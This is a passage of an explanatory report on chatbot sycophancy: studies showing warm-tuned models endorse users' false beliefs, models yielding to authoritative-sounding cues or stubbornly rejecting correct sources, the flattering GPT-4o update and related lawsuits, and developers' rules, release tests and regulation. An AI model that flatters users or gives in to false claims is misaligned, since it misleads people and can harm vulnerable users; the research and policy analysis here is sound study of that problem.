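The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was below that range.

Warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief. But they also made more mistakes when the user suggested no answer, so sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap. Subtracting the gap on those questions leaves about four points, which is a better estimate of how much more the warm models gave in to users.

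Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which is good evidence that the warm style caused most of the damage. The warm models, apart from the smallest Llama, kept their scores on standard tests of maths and general knowledge, so a developer that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

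The models date from 2024, and a company with more elaborate training could reward both accuracy and warmth. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so mistakes in the training data might explain part of the effect.

### Why friendliness is hard to select for alone

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and accuracy might conflict. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on their writing may learn to do the same. People who rate replies may also reward warmth over correctness.

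Either could make the warmer candidate models less accurate on average. As an illustration, suppose the correlation between warmth and accuracy is −0.4. A developer measures both traits perfectly in twenty candidates and releases the one with the highest score:

score = warmth + k × accuracy

Here k is the weight on accuracy. The table shows the expected changes in standard deviations.

| Weight on accuracy (k) | Change in warmth | Change in accuracy |
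|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.4 | +1.7 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A developer that selects models only for warmth unintentionally makes them less accurate. Giving accuracy a modest weight prevents this and reduces warmth very little. But the developer then needs a way to measure accuracy, and there is no answer key for questions such as whether a user should forgive her sister.

There is some evidence that developers can separate the two traits. In the FIGS test, the best prompt greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy without making it withhold validation that people deserved. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they consider it an open question whether this would work.

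### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and use it in training. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override the "root" rules at the top.

One of these rules, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It is a root rule, so a companion app that uses OpenAI's models can't switch it off with an instruction. The document also discourages sycophancy. OpenAI revised it in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false premises, among other changes.

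According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec's section "No other objectives" commits the company to optimising for users' benefit over revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The October version of the Model Spec also treats generating text as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to avoid sycophancy and not to foster reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks Claude for code may be happy never to learn to write it herself, but a person who relies on Claude for company might not endorse that reliance if she thought about it.

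These rules are close to helpfulness as defined at the start, but writing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update, and it acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the rules.

OpenAI also relies partly on competition. It gives companies that build on its models wide freedom, trusting that those that restrict users too much will become less competitive. That is plausible, because users notice when an app refuses to do something. But it is less plausible that competition would discourage flattery that users mistake for an honest opinion.

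### Tests that can block a release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) later presented a set of tests of how well models follow the company's rules.

A test that can block a release can stop a flattering model, even one that users like a lot. But a developer can pass a badly designed test by making its model stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions, each with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half the questions, the model was wrong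 at first and the suggestion was right.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from trustworthy sources, even though half of all the suggestions were correct. A test that counted only how often a model gave in to users would miss this and make Opus 5 look far better. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also made them less willing to accept corrections, whether from a source or from the user. A good release test should therefore check that a model changes its mind when it has good reason to.

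Models can also give in to users too easily. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that a misleading cue reduced the diagnostic accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude by 8 to 14.5 percentage points, and an authoritative cue reduced it by 19 to 32.5 points. A model that resists an ordinary user may still give in to one who sounds like an expert.

Developers also have to decide what to do when tests give conflicting results. OpenAI's August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor in long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, but significantly worse in those about self-harm. OpenAI released it after an online test showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of these subjects. That may have been reasonable, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. But an online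 test on ordinary users can miss harm to a very small group, and difficult simulations are better at finding such harm.

### Waiting to see whether advice helped

A developer can also ask people months later whether the chatbot's advice worked out. By then, people have had time to discover bad advice that they would have rated highly when they received it.

The main weakness of a six-month survey is that it is slow. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, and by August the company was replacing that model's successor, GPT-5.5 Instant. A survey begun in March would have ended in September, too late to help decide whether to keep the model. OpenAI could still use the answers to train a system that predicts long-term benefit from early signs, but that system would be another proxy, which later models could learn to exploit.

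Survey results can also be distorted when users leave. If a chatbot gives bad advice to 200 of its 1,000 users, and half of those 200 quit while everyone else stays, a survey of the remaining 900 would find that 100 of them, or 11%, got bad advice. The true figure is 20%. The developer can avoid this by surveying all current and former users, though former users have less reason to reply.

Even a complete survey will miss mistakes that people never discover. For personal advice, the developer could ask independent experts to judge the replies, but this is expensive, and the experts may disagree about what would have been best for the person.

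### Keeping engagement out of training

If a developer doesn't use messages sent, time spent or return visits as training rewards, the model gets no direct reward for tempting users to stay. This is probably the simplest way to protect against models prompting users to continue, and it takes little effort to adopt.

A developer that doesn't train on engagement can still select for it when choosing which version to release. To prevent this, the developer would also have to keep engagement out of its release decisions, or use it only to detect problems.

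Removing user ratings from training wouldn't necessarily eliminate sycophancy either. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The models agreed with the user's false belief about equally often either way, so at least some factual sycophancy doesn't depend on having the user as an audience. It may come from a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt contains, although earlier training on approval could have strengthened that tendency.

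The experiment used multiple-choice questions, which give a model no chance to comment on a user's marriage or praise a business plan. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether removing approval from training would reduce flattery in personal conversations.

### Letting users choose a personality

ChatGPT users can choose a style and tone, and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. This weakens the pressure to find a single personality that pleases everyone.

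OpenAI also says that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle ranked above a "guideline", the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec. In theory, users can therefore make ChatGPT warmer without making it less honest.

That may be hard to guarantee in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three models to be warm, without extra training. This sometimes made them less accurate, though less consistently than fine-tuning did. When users suggested wrong answers, Qwen's performance fell by up to 14 percentage points and the larger Llama's by up to 12. Those models are older than ChatGPT's current ones, but a developer should test every personality it offers for accuracy and sycophancy, not just the default.

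Letting users choose a model's personality gives the developer another engagement signal. If people who select the friendliest setting send more messages, a company focused on growth may be tempted to make that setting the default.

### How lawsuits change the incentives

Companies can abandon their own rules when following them becomes expensive, but lawsuits can make breaking them more expensive. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the subject of several lawsuits over self-harm, delusional behaviour and what people call AI psychosis. Character.AI has faced similar claims. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's death, and it agreed to settle in January 2026.

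Suppose a more engaging version of a chatbot would earn an extra 10 cents a year from each of a billion users, or $100 million in total, but would also seriously harm one more user in every million, or 1,000 people. If each successful lawsuit costs $6 million, the new version loses money if 17 of those people win, but remains profitable if only ten do.

Much therefore depends on whether injured people can prove what caused the harm. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had poor outcomes, which found sycophantic behaviour in over 70% of them. Without the same figure for users who came to no harm, this can't show that sycophancy caused the outcomes, because a chatbot that flatters everyone will also flatter people who were already becoming ill.

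Lawsuits also address severe harm much better than ordinary flattery. The family of someone who died has a reason to spend years in court, but someone who wasted a month on a bad business plan because a chatbot praised it probably doesn't. Liability may therefore make developers more careful with vulnerable users but do little to reduce everyday flattery.

Settlements also limit the effect on other companies. The developer compensates the families, but no court rules on which features made the product unsafe, so rivals have to guess what they need to change.

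### Rules for companion chatbots

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Its questions covered how the companies test for harm and how they make money from engagement. Such an inquiry can give regulators internal evidence that outsiders rarely see, although it doesn't impose penalties. If a company knows that officials may read its test results, it has more reason to act on bad results, but it also has some reason to avoid testing.

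California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users with suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. These rules target some of the worst outcomes, but a chatbot could flatter an adult for hours without breaking them, and most conversations with teenagers end before the first reminder is due.

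Many chatbot rules rely on telling people that they are talking to a machine. This disclosure prevents one kind of deception but may do little about flattery. Help Net Security reports research showing that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a rational user into delusion despite a warning. Cheng and colleagues also found that labelling a reply as AI-written didn't stop it from influencing people.

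The European Union's AI Act addresses emotions mainly by restricting systems that recognise them from biometric data, such as facial expressions. Those restrictions might not cover a chatbot that infers sadness from a typed message and responds with flattery.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. They set emotional boundaries and call on providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social interaction. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the deadline approached. This suggests that regulation can remove products that users' choices had kept on the market.

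Such rules could also remove companions that helped people, because closing a service may be cheaper than showing that it doesn't make users dependent. Help Net Security points out that current safety tests check for prohibited statements and don't measure effects that build up over weeks or months. Regulators would need those measurements to know whether a lonely person who talks to a companion every night is benefiting or withdrawing from friends.
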